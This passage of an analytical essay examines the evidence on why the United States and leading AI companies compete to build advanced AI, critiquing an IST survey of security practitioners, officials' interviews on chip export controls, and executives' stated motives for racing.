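None of the published questions, including those in the 13 additional charts in Appendix A, covers why the United States competes to build advanced AI or why respondents support or oppose competing. The closest chart shows that 72% of the nuclear specialists were at least moderately concerned that AI in nuclear command systems would intensify an arms race, but this measures their view of a consequence of competing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not reproduce the questionnaire, so they may have asked about motives without reporting the answers.

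The best evidence of a security motive comes from a question in which respondents ranked their concerns about the military use of AI. The concern "adversary AI systems degrading US technological superiority" had the third-highest average ranking, behind AI speeding up decisions beyond human command and autonomous weapons killing without human authorisation. Fear of losing the American lead is therefore common among respondents. But the question covered only dangers, so it could not have revealed a wish for profit or prestige.

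Answers to the question on speed and safety do not distinguish between motives either. One official might choose speed because a Chinese lead could expose American power stations to attack, and another because the technology industry supports jobs in their home state. An official who chose safety might fear uncontrolled AI, or might think that reliable systems would win more foreign customers. Identifying the motive would have required asking each person what they would want if the reason they gave no longer applied.

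Only two or three of the 111 respondents strongly prioritised speed, which casts doubt on the common picture of a national-security community that wants speed at almost any cost. Yet official policy was less cautious than most of the respondents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its makers intend. The respondents may have had little say in that strategy, or some of them may support such policies at work but have doubts in private. Officials' private remarks to interviewers are better suited to exploring this than survey percentages.

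### What the people who did not answer could change

IST heard from fewer than a third of the people it invited. If all 111 respondents answered the question on speed and safety, the rounded percentages imply that 35 of them favoured safety and 32 favoured speed. Nobody knows what the other 239 invitees think. If none of them favoured safety, the share among all invitees would be 35 / 350, or 10%. If every one of them did, it would be (35 + 239) / 350, or 78%. The same calculation gives these worst-case bounds for other questions:

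| Answer | Respondents (approx.) | Share of respondents | Possible share of all 350 invitees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours safety | 35 | 32% | 10% to 78% |
| Favours speed | 32 | 29% | 9% to 77% |
| Wants a balance | 42 | 38% | 12% to 80% |
| Puts highly autonomous general AI first | 11 | 10% | 3% to 71% |
| Expects AI to raise US–China escalation risk | 60 | 54% | 17% to 85% |
| Supports arms control for AI weapons | 68 | 61% | 19% to 88% |
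| Wants humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 107 | 96% | 31% to 99% |

Each range is about 68 points wide because 68% of the invitees did not complete the survey. Other knowledge can sometimes narrow a range. For example, it is hard to believe that all 239 nonrespondents would let AI decide to use nuclear weapons, so the true figure in the last row is surely far above 31%.

There is no comparable reason to rule out much of the range for speed and safety, and a moderate difference in willingness to respond could reverse the result. Suppose half of the invitees who favoured safety completed the survey, but only a quarter of those who favoured speed. The 35 respondents who favoured safety would then represent 70 invitees, and the 32 who favoured speed would represent 128, so 20% of all invitees would favour safety and 37% would favour speed. The other 152 invitees would include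 44 respondents, an ordinary response rate of 29%. Readers could not detect this from the published results.

Those response rates are invented, and the real bias could run the other way. People worried about AI had a reason to spend most of an hour on a project that IST had publicly named the AI Risk Barometer, but people who thought the government was too timid also had a reason to take part. The $150 may have attracted a few invitees with no strong views, although it probably mattered little to a former under secretary.

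The bounds apply only to the 350 people IST invited. IST found them through its own contacts and those contacts' suggestions, so they may differ from American national-security practitioners in general. The response rate doesn't indicate how large any such difference is.

### The foreword's claims about bias and caution

Reiner and Shanahan wrote that IST had chosen the sample size "to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction". But a larger sample reduces random error, not selection bias. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the 32% who favoured safety. The foreword also describes the survey as "conversations with over 100 experts", although 95 of the 111 filled in a form.

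The foreword describes respondents' preferred balance of speed and safety as "already tilted toward caution", and the survey's findings as "a verdict this community has already reached". On this question, 35 respondents chose caution and 32 chose speed, so speed would have led if two of the 35 had switched. A fair coin tossed 67 times would give a split at least this uneven about 81% of the time.

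The way people answered could also explain a gap this small. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the 16 people who answered in interviews may have given more socially acceptable answers, but think this is unlikely to have affected the overall results much. That is reasonable for the finding that 96% wanted humans to control nuclear weapons, but two interviewees choosing safety to sound responsible would have been enough to put safety ahead of speed. All respondents also saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour the options listed first.

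The strength of respondents' views is better evidence of caution. About 13 strongly prioritised safety and 2 strongly prioritised speed, a split that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the two views were equally common. The same imbalance may not exist among all 350 invitees, because people who feel strongly about AI risk were probably more likely to complete the survey.

### The sponsor

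The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey and partnered with IST on it. In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. FLI also funds advocacy by others. For example, its *2025 Grants* lists support for a media project intended to raise public awareness and influence AI regulation.

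A sponsor can affect a survey through the choice of questions. The Institute for Security and Technology announced the project in *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), three months before work on the questionnaire began. The stated aims already included studying a catastrophic loss of control over AI and how much risk policymakers would tolerate. The published questions cover the probability of losing control, of a catastrophe and of human extinction, but none covers how likely the United States is to fall behind China or how much harm that would do. Respondents therefore had more opportunities to express alarm about AI itself than about losing the race.

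Sponsorship may also have affected the publicity. The Institute for Security and Technology press release gives the 61% figure but omits that it comes from only 56 people. It also reports that 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, when 33% was the median probability respondents gave. Mauro records that Tkeshelashvili described respondents at the launch event as "very confident" that this would happen, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 33%. FLI's representative called the survey a "wake up call for policymakers". The mistakes may have come from haste, but readers who saw only the publicity would probably think respondents were more worried and more united than they were.

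IST also had a continuing financial relationship with FLI. On 11 August 2026, after the survey ended but before its results were published, the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) announced another joint project, with an initial grant of $875,000.

There is no sign that FLI altered the data. IST's policy makes the researchers solely responsible for their conclusions, and two of the four work for a separate organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers also published findings that an advocacy group might have preferred to leave out. For example, most respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1%, and several dismissed the concepts of human-level AI and superintelligence as unhelpful or commercially motivated. The sponsorship justifies checking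 IST's summaries against its percentages, but not discarding the percentages.

### A survey of China experts

In December 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another American think tank, surveyed people who knew more about China than about AI. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports online answers from 79 former American officials and China specialists, most of whom had more than 20 years' experience and could speak Mandarin. Lin and colleagues write only that they contacted "dozens" of people, so nobody can calculate a response rate or worst-case bounds. Their percentages also need some care, because they describe a single respondent as 3% of the sample, which cannot be right if all 79 answered that question.

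None of the results Lin and colleagues report concerns AI. The closest are about rare earths, minerals that many industries need and that are mostly processed in China. Over two-thirds of respondents thought China had "played its hand well" by restricting exports during the 2025 trade war, and 52% thought it could keep using this leverage for up to five more years. Another 30% expected the leverage to last more than ten years. These answers suggest that many experts see dependence on Chinese supplies as a weakness, which would fit a security motive for competing over technology. But the survey did not ask whether that was why the United States competed.

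The survey did cover China's motives in the trade negotiations. About 65% of respondents thought China's strategy was both offensive and defensive, 27% thought it mainly offensive and fewer than 10% mainly defensive. These categories describe China's behavior better than its motives, since a government can take the offensive out of fear. The respondents were also judging a rival from outside. Many American analysts of the Soviet Union, who also had long experience, misread the purpose of its surplus missiles.

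## What American officials have told interviewers about competing with China

Journalists have asked the officials who made the policy why the United States competes with China over AI, a question the survey of 111 practitioners did not cover. The best-known account is Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column published on 18 January, two days before President Biden left office. Its reporters wrote that Biden's senior officials had talked to them about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but that every background conversation "came back to China". In private, the officials were "unusually blunt" that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead, and "basically said" that "nothing else matters".

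That last sentence is the reporters' paraphrase. Under background terms, as Evans describes them, reporters cannot quote the officials. The column also does not give the number of officials, the dates or the questions. Paraphrases tend to become more definite as other people repeat them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article critical of the race story, repeats the sentence without the word "basically".

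The reporters' paraphrase also leaves the officials' motives unclear, because it identifies China as the rival but doesn't include what harm they expected from losing. An official who wants to beat China may fear Chinese weapons, want American firms to keep their customers, or simply dislike coming second.

Officials also expressed concern about China in public. In the same column, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke on the record about the need to stay ahead of it. Biden's televised farewell address three days earlier had combined a warning about the technology industry with a call to beat China, according to *Rein In Tech, But Beat China* (Webster, 2025). Officials seem to have said only in private that China ranked above everything else.

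Some of their actions are hard to reconcile with that ranking. In 2024 the Biden administration sent a large delegation to Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI with Chinese officials, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed not to let AI control nuclear weapons. Sullivan has since argued for what 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach* calls "managed competition", in which the two countries "compete like hell" but keep enough guardrails to prevent conflict.

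### Sullivan's planning exercise

In TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, Sullivan also described a planning exercise he started in 2022. He said it was meant to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any task better than a person. Officials from the departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, the White House science office and the intelligence director's office met in the White House Situation Room. They tried to anticipate what the United States and China would do, partly by "playing them against each other". The details are still secret, and Sullivan would not say how the exercise ended.

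In a January 2026 interview for The Verge, *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, Tina Nguyen asked Sullivan whether any scenario had private companies' interests winning out over the government's. "I confess that we did not factor in the possibility" of loosening export controls, Sullivan replied. The controls had stopped American firms from selling advanced AI chips to China, but President Trump relaxed them after the head of the chipmaker Nvidia lobbied him. Sullivan said this oversight was perhaps "a failure of imagination on my part". In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he said he had expected the controls to survive because the first Trump administration had started them.

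The admission is mildly embarrassing, which makes it more believable than a claim to have foreseen everything. It suggests that the planners assumed they and their successors would be motivated by security. But it also suits Sullivan's current argument that Trump has done something no responsible official would have considered.

The chip controls did not originate in the exercise. In a 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden officials about China policy. They found that the technology staff of the National Security Council (NSC) had decided to restrict chips by the summer of 2021, and that a first plan was ready by the end of that year. The exercise could still have influenced the final decision in October 2022, but nobody outside government can check, since both published accounts depend on Sullivan's word.

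### Why the Biden administration restricted chips

The former officials Chivvis and Hsia interviewed mostly cited security reasons. They expected AI to bring disproportionate military and economic gains to whichever country mastered it first. The NSC's technology staff believed that AI's abilities grew exponentially with computing power, so a small restriction now would have large effects later. Ben Buchanan, one of Biden's technology advisers, recalled in *Ben Buchanan on AI* that he had held similar beliefs in 2021 but could not prove them to anyone. He said this in late 2025, when he thought events had proved him right, and people tend to remember their successful predictions as firmer than they were.

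Treasury officials wanted milder controls because they thought that China would catch up anyway and that Chinese dependence on American chips would give Washington leverage in later negotiations. They distrusted China too, so they disagreed with the NSC mostly about methods.

Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, gives a simpler reason for them in *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*. He says military planners would rather face a Chinese opponent with inferior technology, whether or not AI was near a turning point. This comes close to a counterfactual test of one motive. If his account of himself is accurate, he would have supported the controls even if he had thought AGI was a fantasy.

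The administration's actions are stronger evidence than its members' recollections. It restricted the chips knowing that American firms would lose sales and that relations with China would suffer, and despite what one NSC official called a "scorched-earth campaign" by companies such as Nvidia. A government competing mainly for export revenue would probably have given way.

Status is harder to rule out as a motive. The United States had previously aimed to keep China about two generations of chips behind, but the Biden administration decided to seek the largest lead it could get. Officials justified the change on technical grounds, saying that China would soon be able to match advanced chips by combining many older ones. But people who wanted a large lead for its own sake would have made the same decision.

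### Markets, rank and ideology

Officials of the second Trump administration talk more about markets. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told Axios in *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) that the race covers chips, models and applications, and that the aim is for most of the world to use American ones, partly for economic reasons. David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI at the time, said in January 2025 that Americans should not accept a world in which China could "reap the economic and military benefits" of winning.

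The emphasis on markets fits what these officials expected of AI. Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's AI plan until August 2025, told TIME that most people in the administration thought an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was unlikely. People who doubt it will happen have less reason to fear reaching AGI second. Some may have changed their minds since. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model that can break into computer systems, led the White House to explore talks with Beijing in May 2026.

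Market share can also serve national security. Sullivan told Axios that the investor Marc Andreessen had made "a very fair point" in arguing that a national security adviser should want the world's AI to run on "American rails". This makes the motive for Trump's chip sales hard to determine. His administration let Nvidia sell a powerful chip, the H200, to China in return for 25% of the proceeds, which suggests a material motive. But Transformer reports that Sacks wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips so that China would have less incentive to make its own. Biden's Treasury had made much the same argument.

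Officials do not all share the same reason. An unnamed senior White House official told WIRED that the debate over restricting Chinese AI models was "an argument with ten sides".

American officials invoke status more often in public than in private. In the foreword to his AI plan, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race* includes a clip of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling the United States "an AI superpower" with China second. Officials may find it awkward to admit in an interview that they want to be first, but politicians seem comfortable saying so to voters. Both men could defend the lead on security grounds, and Trump did, so their words alone do not show that status was what motivated them.

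Biden had the clearest ideological motive. He saw a historic contest between democracies and autocracies, a view that one former State Department official attributed to his having grown up in the Cold War. Chivvis and Hsia could not tell how far his advisers shared it. They report that his reasoning on the chip controls was about security, since he thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives.

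### Whether private talk is more truthful

Officials gave all four kinds of reason in public. The remarks they made only anonymously were mostly about tactics. One told Chivvis and Hsia that China's furious reaction to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 "enabled us to pull the trigger" on the chip controls. Another said that, apart from one law subsidising chip factories, the argument about competing with China "didn't tend to move people that much" in Congress. This contradicts a common view in Washington, expressed by Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who told Transformer that "you can get it done" if a proposal has the word China attached.

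Chivvis and Hsia also write that some people in the administration and Congress were tempted to exaggerate the Chinese threat to justify higher budgets. That would be a material motive like the one Hines found in the Soviet defence industry, and officials would be unlikely to admit to it on the record. But they cite no interview for the claim, so it is unclear whether an official admitted to this or accused someone else of it.

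There is a reasonable case for believing officials who speak anonymously, since they do not have to reassure voters who worry about jobs or allies who dislike talk of an arms race, but they still have an audience. In May 2026, just before Trump's state visit to China, a senior official told reporters anonymously that the White House wanted a channel for discussing AI with Beijing. This was a diplomatic message as much as a disclosure, because Chinese diplomats could read it in the newspaper and the White House could disown it if the visit went badly.

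Biden's officials also had something to gain from talking to Axios. Critics accused them of holding American AI back, and Andreessen, who was advising Trump's transition team, had called his own discussions with them "absolutely horrifying". Officials facing that charge would want influential reporters to believe that competition with China had always been their priority, whether or not it had been. The remark is therefore only weak evidence of a security motive, as is a chief executive's talk of a foreign rival.

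The reporters also chose what to print. A column saying that officials cared only about China is more striking than one saying that they had several concerns and weighed China most heavily. Readers cannot tell which better describes the conversations, or whether the reporters kept bringing up China themselves.

Leaving office removes some of these incentives and creates others. Tarun Chhabra, who led the NSC's technology staff, now works for Anthropic, which supports chip controls. When he argues in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that "we shouldn't try to make this a close race", he is also taking his employer's side. But he pushed for the same controls in government, years before he joined the company, which suggests that his view didn't come from his job there.

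### What an interview study should disclose

No academic study seems to have interviewed American officials specifically about why they compete over AI. The Carnegie study comes closest, but it covers all of Biden's China policy and devotes only part of a chapter to AI. Studies based on interviews with powerful people are uncommon in general. Tuncel, in *Elite Interviewing in Political Science*, searched 13 leading journals from 2000 to 2023 and found 145 such articles among 14,750, or about 1%. Only 7% of the 145 were about American politics.

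Tuncel then checked which details the articles disclosed about their interviews. The table shows the share of articles that omitted each detail, and whether three of the sources on American officials disclosed it.

| Detail | Share of articles omitting it (Tuncel) | Carnegie Endowment study | Axios background conversations | The Verge interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of interviewees | 26% | Given (33) | Omitted | Given (1) |
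| How the interviewer recruited them | 71% | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| List of interviewees or their roles | 82% | Partly given, in endnotes | Omitted | Given |
| Questions asked | 90% | Omitted | Omitted | Given, after editing |
| Reason for granting or refusing anonymity | 88% | Omitted | Omitted | Not applicable |

Journalists follow different rules, since background sources would soon stop talking to a reporter who listed them by role. But the missing details still matter. For example, if Chivvis and Hsia found their 33 officials through a few well-connected colleagues, their account could underrepresent the Treasury's side of the argument. Tuncel recommends reporting who could not be interviewed, since refusals are also evidence, and praises one article whose appendix includes the response rate, the interview guide and the method of recording.

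The Carnegie study's endnotes give the date of each interview, the official's rough position and whether the conversation took place in person. Even this partial disclosure helps readers judge the evidence. One of the study's most dramatic claims is that officials in early 2021 saw a real risk of military defeat by China before 2030, and the only source cited for it is an August 2025 interview with a former White House official. Chivvis and Hsia warn that their interviewees may have engaged in "self-aggrandizements", and say they checked the accounts against news reports from the time. They also mention that several future Biden officials had helped to write a Carnegie report in 2020, which is relevant to the study's conclusion that the administration's China policy was "impressive statecraft".

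Sharing transcripts would allow a stricter check, but even academics rarely do it. Only two of Tuncel's 145 articles offered transcripts or recordings on request. The obstacle is partly legal for national-security officials. Sullivan, for example, could not legally release the records of his 2022 exercise.

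## Long interviews with the heads of AI companies

The heads of AI companies have spoken about their race at much greater length than American officials have, sometimes in recorded interviews that last hours. Three books draw on such conversations: *The Scaling Era* (2025) by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Empire of AI* (2025) by the reporter Karen Hao, and *The AGI Chronicles* (2026) by the technology journalist Kevin Roose. The most relevant leaders are Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its competitor xAI.

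### Who talked to each author

Patel's interviews are the easiest to check because he released them as podcasts, some more than seven hours long. *Between Hype and History*, a review of his book in American Affairs, reports more than 100 recorded conversations and many unrecorded ones. He interviewed executives including Zuckerberg, Amodei, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, but the review does not mention interviews with Altman or Musk. It notes that the book leaves out two prominent critics of current methods, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus. Patel mostly asked how AI works and when it will surpass people. None of the book's eight main chapters is about why the companies compete, so motives come up mainly in passing.

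According to the publisher's description of *The AGI Chronicles* (2026) on NetGalley, Roose conducted more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and used unpublished company documents and research memos. The description does not give the terms of the interviews or name anyone who refused. It does not list Meta or xAI among the companies, so much of what Roose reports about Musk may come from former colleagues and rivals.

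Hao relied more on people outside the leaders' control. According to her author's note, she conducted more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI executives and employees. OpenAI and Altman chose not to cooperate. Hao writes that she quoted internal messages from copies or court filings, and confirmed scenes with at least two people or with records from the time. She also interviewed Kenyan contractors who had read abusive text so that OpenAI could build a filter for it. According to the headline of *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025), an interview with Hao, Altman "tried to discredit" her book.

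The leaders therefore cooperated mostly with authors they had reason to trust, which is a form of selection bias. Patel heard their reasons directly but seldom challenged their motives. Hao challenged those motives but had to infer Altman's reasons from what other people remembered.

### What the leaders have said, and how others read them

Amodei has the longest record of worrying about AI in public. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a 62-page transcript from October 2013 in which Amodei debates how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. He did not work in the technology industry at the time. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he said he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety and hoped they could cooperate.

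Roose's reading of Amodei is darker. VandeHei (2026) condenses it in *How to think about the AI gods* from Roose's book, interviews and podcast appearances. Amodei has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did, and who later tried to restrain its use. Amodei also used to give new employees a history of the bomb. VandeHei concludes that Amodei thinks he "must get there before the reckless do", but finds it unclear whether the reckless are China or Altman. If Amodei mainly fears Altman, an agreement with China would not reassure him. Szilard's case is also a warning, because he sincerely feared a German bomb but the German project turned out to be far behind.

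In his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that the benefits of AGI were so great that stopping it forever was neither possible nor desirable. This combines a prediction with a value judgment, and either would be enough to justify going ahead. In VandeHei's summary of Roose, Altman wants to be biggest and fastest "at almost any cost", but his purpose is "the mystery". Hao was similarly unsure, saying in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that it was "really hard to figure out" whether Altman believed in AGI's promise and dangers or had found such beliefs politically useful. Roose and Hao were left with the same doubt despite their very different access, though both talked to people who had worked with Altman and may have heard it from some of the same ones.

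Hassabis describes himself as a reluctant competitor. He told The Guardian in 2025 that he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and produced more tools like AlphaFold, his company's program for predicting protein shapes. According to VandeHei, Roose accepts much of this. Hassabis had expected scientists and world leaders to govern the laboratory that built AGI, and he doubted the strategy that gave his rivals their lead, which was simply to train larger models. But VandeHei also writes that Hassabis is "scrambling to recapture his magic and glory", which would be a status motive. Hassabis doesn't mention this motive in his own account, but few people in his position would.

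Musk has warned about AI in stronger language than the others, calling it "far more dangerous than nukes". Gregory recounts in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* that Musk urged a room of American governors to regulate AI in 2017, less than a week after a colleague had emailed him a plan for OpenAI to dominate the field. When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well.

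Zuckerberg's reasons sound more commercial. In a 2024 letter about giving away Meta's models, he complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build on iPhones, and said he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. That year, Patel asked him how he had known to buy so many advanced chips in 2022, before ChatGPT made them scarce. Zuckerberg said Meta had been short of chips for Reels, its short-video service, while trying to catch up with TikTok. He decided to order enough for Reels and then double the order so that the company would never run short again.

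This answer is close to evidence of a motive he acted on, because it ties a particular purchase to a particular problem. It is also mildly unflattering, like Sullivan's admission about the chip controls. It suggests that fear of losing to a video app helped put Meta in the race, but it does not explain why he has spent far more since.

### The argument that it is "better us than them"

The most common explanation for racing is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for one's own company to build it than for someone less careful to do so. Musk gave a version of this argument when he launched xAI, and Roose attributes another to Amodei. The argument depends on four premises: (1) somebody will build powerful AI even if the company stays out, (2) whoever builds it first will have a large influence on how it turns out, (3) the company would be more careful than the one that would otherwise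 win, and (4) its joining will not make the race so much faster or more reckless that it cancels the benefit.

A simple model shows how much depends on the last premise. Let r be the chance of a catastrophe if the rival wins, and s the smaller chance if we do. If we join the race, we win with probability w, but the added competition raises the risk by d whoever wins. If we stay out, the risk is r. The risk of joining is w(s + d) + (1 − w)(r + d), which simplifies to r − w(r − s) + d. Joining therefore lowers the risk only if w(r − s) exceeds d.

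Suppose, with invented figures, that r is 20%, s is 10% and w is 40%. Having a careful company in the race then cuts the risk by four percentage points. If the extra competition adds three points, joining lowers the total from 20% to 19% and the argument works, but if it adds five, the total rises to 21%.

The first premise is just as fragile. If the three-point penalty stays the same but there is a 10% chance that nobody will build the technology if we stay out, the risk of staying out is 90% of 20%, or 18%, lower than the 19% risk of joining. A leader who is only slightly too sure that AI is inevitable can reach the wrong answer in good faith.

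Acting on the premises can also help make them true. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after falling out with Altman. Each new company gave the others another reason to think that AI was coming whatever they did. Each leader also estimates r and s for himself. If several leaders each think their own company is the most careful, at most one of them is right. If the companies are equally careful, r equals s and each new entrant only adds to the danger.

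### Why the argument does not identify the motive

A security-driven leader would mean the argument literally, because he fears what a careless rival might do. An ideological leader would stress the word "us", because he believes people with his values should control the technology. A profit-driven leader could use the argument to reassure employees and regulators who would dislike hearing that the company was racing for revenue. A leader who wanted to be first for the sake of rank would gain a reason to do what he already wanted to do.

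So hearing the argument should barely change a listener's estimate of the motive, for the same reason that a mention of a foreign rival barely does. A better question is what the leader would do if one of the premises were false, for example if a competitor were both ahead and more careful. A leader driven only by fear that competitors will be careless should be relieved, and might even help the competitor. One who wants to be first would be disappointed, and one who wants profit would still need customers.

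OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. One would expect this policy from a security-driven company. But the promise commits OpenAI to little, because OpenAI decides which projects qualify. It still competes with both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which could mean that it never intended to keep the promise, or that it sincerely believes neither rival has met the conditions.

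### The dispute over sincerity

The economist Tyler Cowen believes what the leaders say about their motives. *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026) draws on a review copy of Roose's book, whose main theme Cowen takes to be the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk. In his view, each man distrusts the other two with very powerful AI and sincerely believes the world would be best served if his own company won. Cowen considers it too cynical to think they compete just for money, since all three already have plenty.

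Cowen thinks the executives want power, meaning the ability to achieve their ends before others do, and see little conflict between their own power and the general good. He says they worry about safety, but "all the more sincerely" about losing the race, so he expects them to pursue victory in the market more than favours from regulators. This doesn't alarm him, and he hopes that the leading companies will roughly tie.

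Of the four motives, this is mainly the ideological one, with some security and status mixed in. Cowen's phrase is "a lot of competition and a lot of ego". But if ego is a large part of the motive, a leader may believe his company should win because he wants to win. The belief would then be sincere, but it would not be why he races.

Cowen's two pieces of evidence don't fully support his conclusion. A leader who is already rich doesn't need a larger salary, but his company still needs enormous sums, and rich people often still want to be richer than their rivals. Cowen's other evidence is that companies are spending more on computing even while they talk about a pause. He calls this "the real variable to watch", and he is right that spending is harder to fake than words. The spending casts doubt on any theory in which leaders put safety above everything else. But a leader who wanted revenue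 or rank would buy the same computers, so it gives little reason to prefer Cowen's theory to the alternatives.

He has also interviewed Altman on stage, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Meeting someone can improve a judgement of their character, but Roose counts persuading people in conversation among Altman's skills.

Hao is more critical, but she does not simply accuse the leaders of lying. She calls companies such as OpenAI empires because they gather economic and political power at other people's expense. She also thinks the industry has a "huge ideological component", a "quasi-religious" faith that AGI will solve humanity's problems. She compares this to colonial empires, which also combined profit with a belief that justified it. People inside such a company could be entirely sincere, and their sincerity would help it grow.

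Despite their difference in tone, Hao and Cowen both think that belief matters and that the leaders want power. They disagree most about whether the belief deserves respect, and about Altman, whom Cowen considers sincere. Hao also regards AGI as an unscientific idea, and in 2025 she dismissed it as "a tiny possibility on the far-off horizon". AI's progress since then makes that dismissal hard to defend and weakens her case that the belief rests on faith, but it doesn't weaken her point that the belief is useful to the people who hold it.

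Alexander makes a stronger case that the executives sincerely believe AI is dangerous. He is answering critics who say that companies invented the danger to impress customers, distract from present harms or persuade governments to shut out competitors. He notes that many AI researchers outside the companies are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Amodei's worries in 2013 are also good evidence, because he had no company to promote.

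This shows that the fear is real, but not that the companies race because of it. Amodei could have feared AI since 2013 and still have founded Anthropic partly because he wanted to lead. Alexander himself quotes a story about mixed motives at OpenAI. Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired as an ethics adviser in 2017, told The New Yorker that he presented executives with a plan to avoid an arms race, but Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is Hedley's memory of an argument he lost. Brockman's private journal, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is a more direct source on what Brockman wanted.

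Cowen's view would gain support if leaders gave the same reasons in private as in public and made sacrifices for them. A leader might turn down a profitable product on safety grounds, or agree to outside checks that bind his own company as tightly as its rivals. Some former employees have risked such sacrifices. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although Alexander reports that this could have cost him $2 million in shares. The leaders' calls for a slowdown in 2026 are harder to judge, because a coordinated slowdown would hurt each of them less than stopping alone.

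Hao's view would gain support if leaders' beliefs changed with their audience or their need for money. VandeHei reports that many former colleagues accuse Altman of telling different people different things. He also notes that Altman turned a non-profit into a company preparing to sell shares to the public, but a sincere believer who needed expensive computers would also have had to raise money. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had given up its safety commitments whenever they became expensive and kept the ones that cost nothing.

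### Why business leaders are hard to interview

Management researchers have interviewed chief executives for decades and have met most of these problems. Solarino and Aguinis (2020), in *Challenges and Best-practice Recommendations for Designing and Conducting Interviews with Elite Informants*, reviewed 46 sources and wrote to 62 scholars who had recently published such research. Of the 37 who gave usable answers, 78% named access as a main difficulty, 30% named getting honest answers and 16% named bias in what interviewees said. Solarino and Aguinis add that business leaders tend to be more suspicious than other elites because they fear helping a competitor.

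Chief executives are also trained spokesmen. Ma, Seidl and McNulty (2020), in *Challenges and practices of interviewing business elites*, observe that managing impressions is part of an executive's daily work, and that executives who know management theory may answer with textbook concepts. An AI executive can similarly use the language of arms races and coordination problems to describe his own company as if he were an outside analyst. Solarino and Aguinis warn that an interviewer may be charmed into overrating what a powerful person says.

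Investors are always part of the audience, so a leader who says that AGI is close and that only a few companies can build it is also giving them a reason to buy shares in his company. Recruits may matter as much, since a few hundred researchers can decide which company leads. According to a Fortune headline that ran beside Lichtenberg's *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned those companies down. This makes Anthropic's reasons for existing a recruiting tool and a way to put pressure on competitors. Amodei may believe those reasons, but he would have an incentive to repeat them even if he didn't.

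Friendly interviewers get more access. American Affairs describes Patel as "open-minded, if not sympathetic" to his subjects' project and says that he rarely raises the controversies around them, which helps them think aloud. He has never worked for an AI company, but he knows enough about the technology to press them on details. But the review calls the book "a community talking to itself", in which almost everyone takes the prospect of very powerful AI seriously. A leader interviewed in that setting is unlikely to be asked why he should build it at all.

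Solarino and Aguinis found that 76% of the scholars they surveyed had relied on convenience samples or on interviewees recommending one another when they could not get a better sample. They advise researchers to talk early to people outside their own networks, and later to look for cases that might contradict the emerging pattern. In research on the AI race, those cases could be executives who decided not to build frontier models, or investors who declined to fund them.

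Rivals are another source of evidence about what executives want. All seven founders of Anthropic once worked at OpenAI, so some of the people who know Altman best now compete with him. Their accounts may be true, but they would have reasons to express distrust of him publicly whether or not he deserved it. Such testimony is often better evidence about the speaker than about the rival. If Amodei says privately that Altman cannot be trusted, that helps to show what Amodei is afraid of, but it does not establish what Altman wants.

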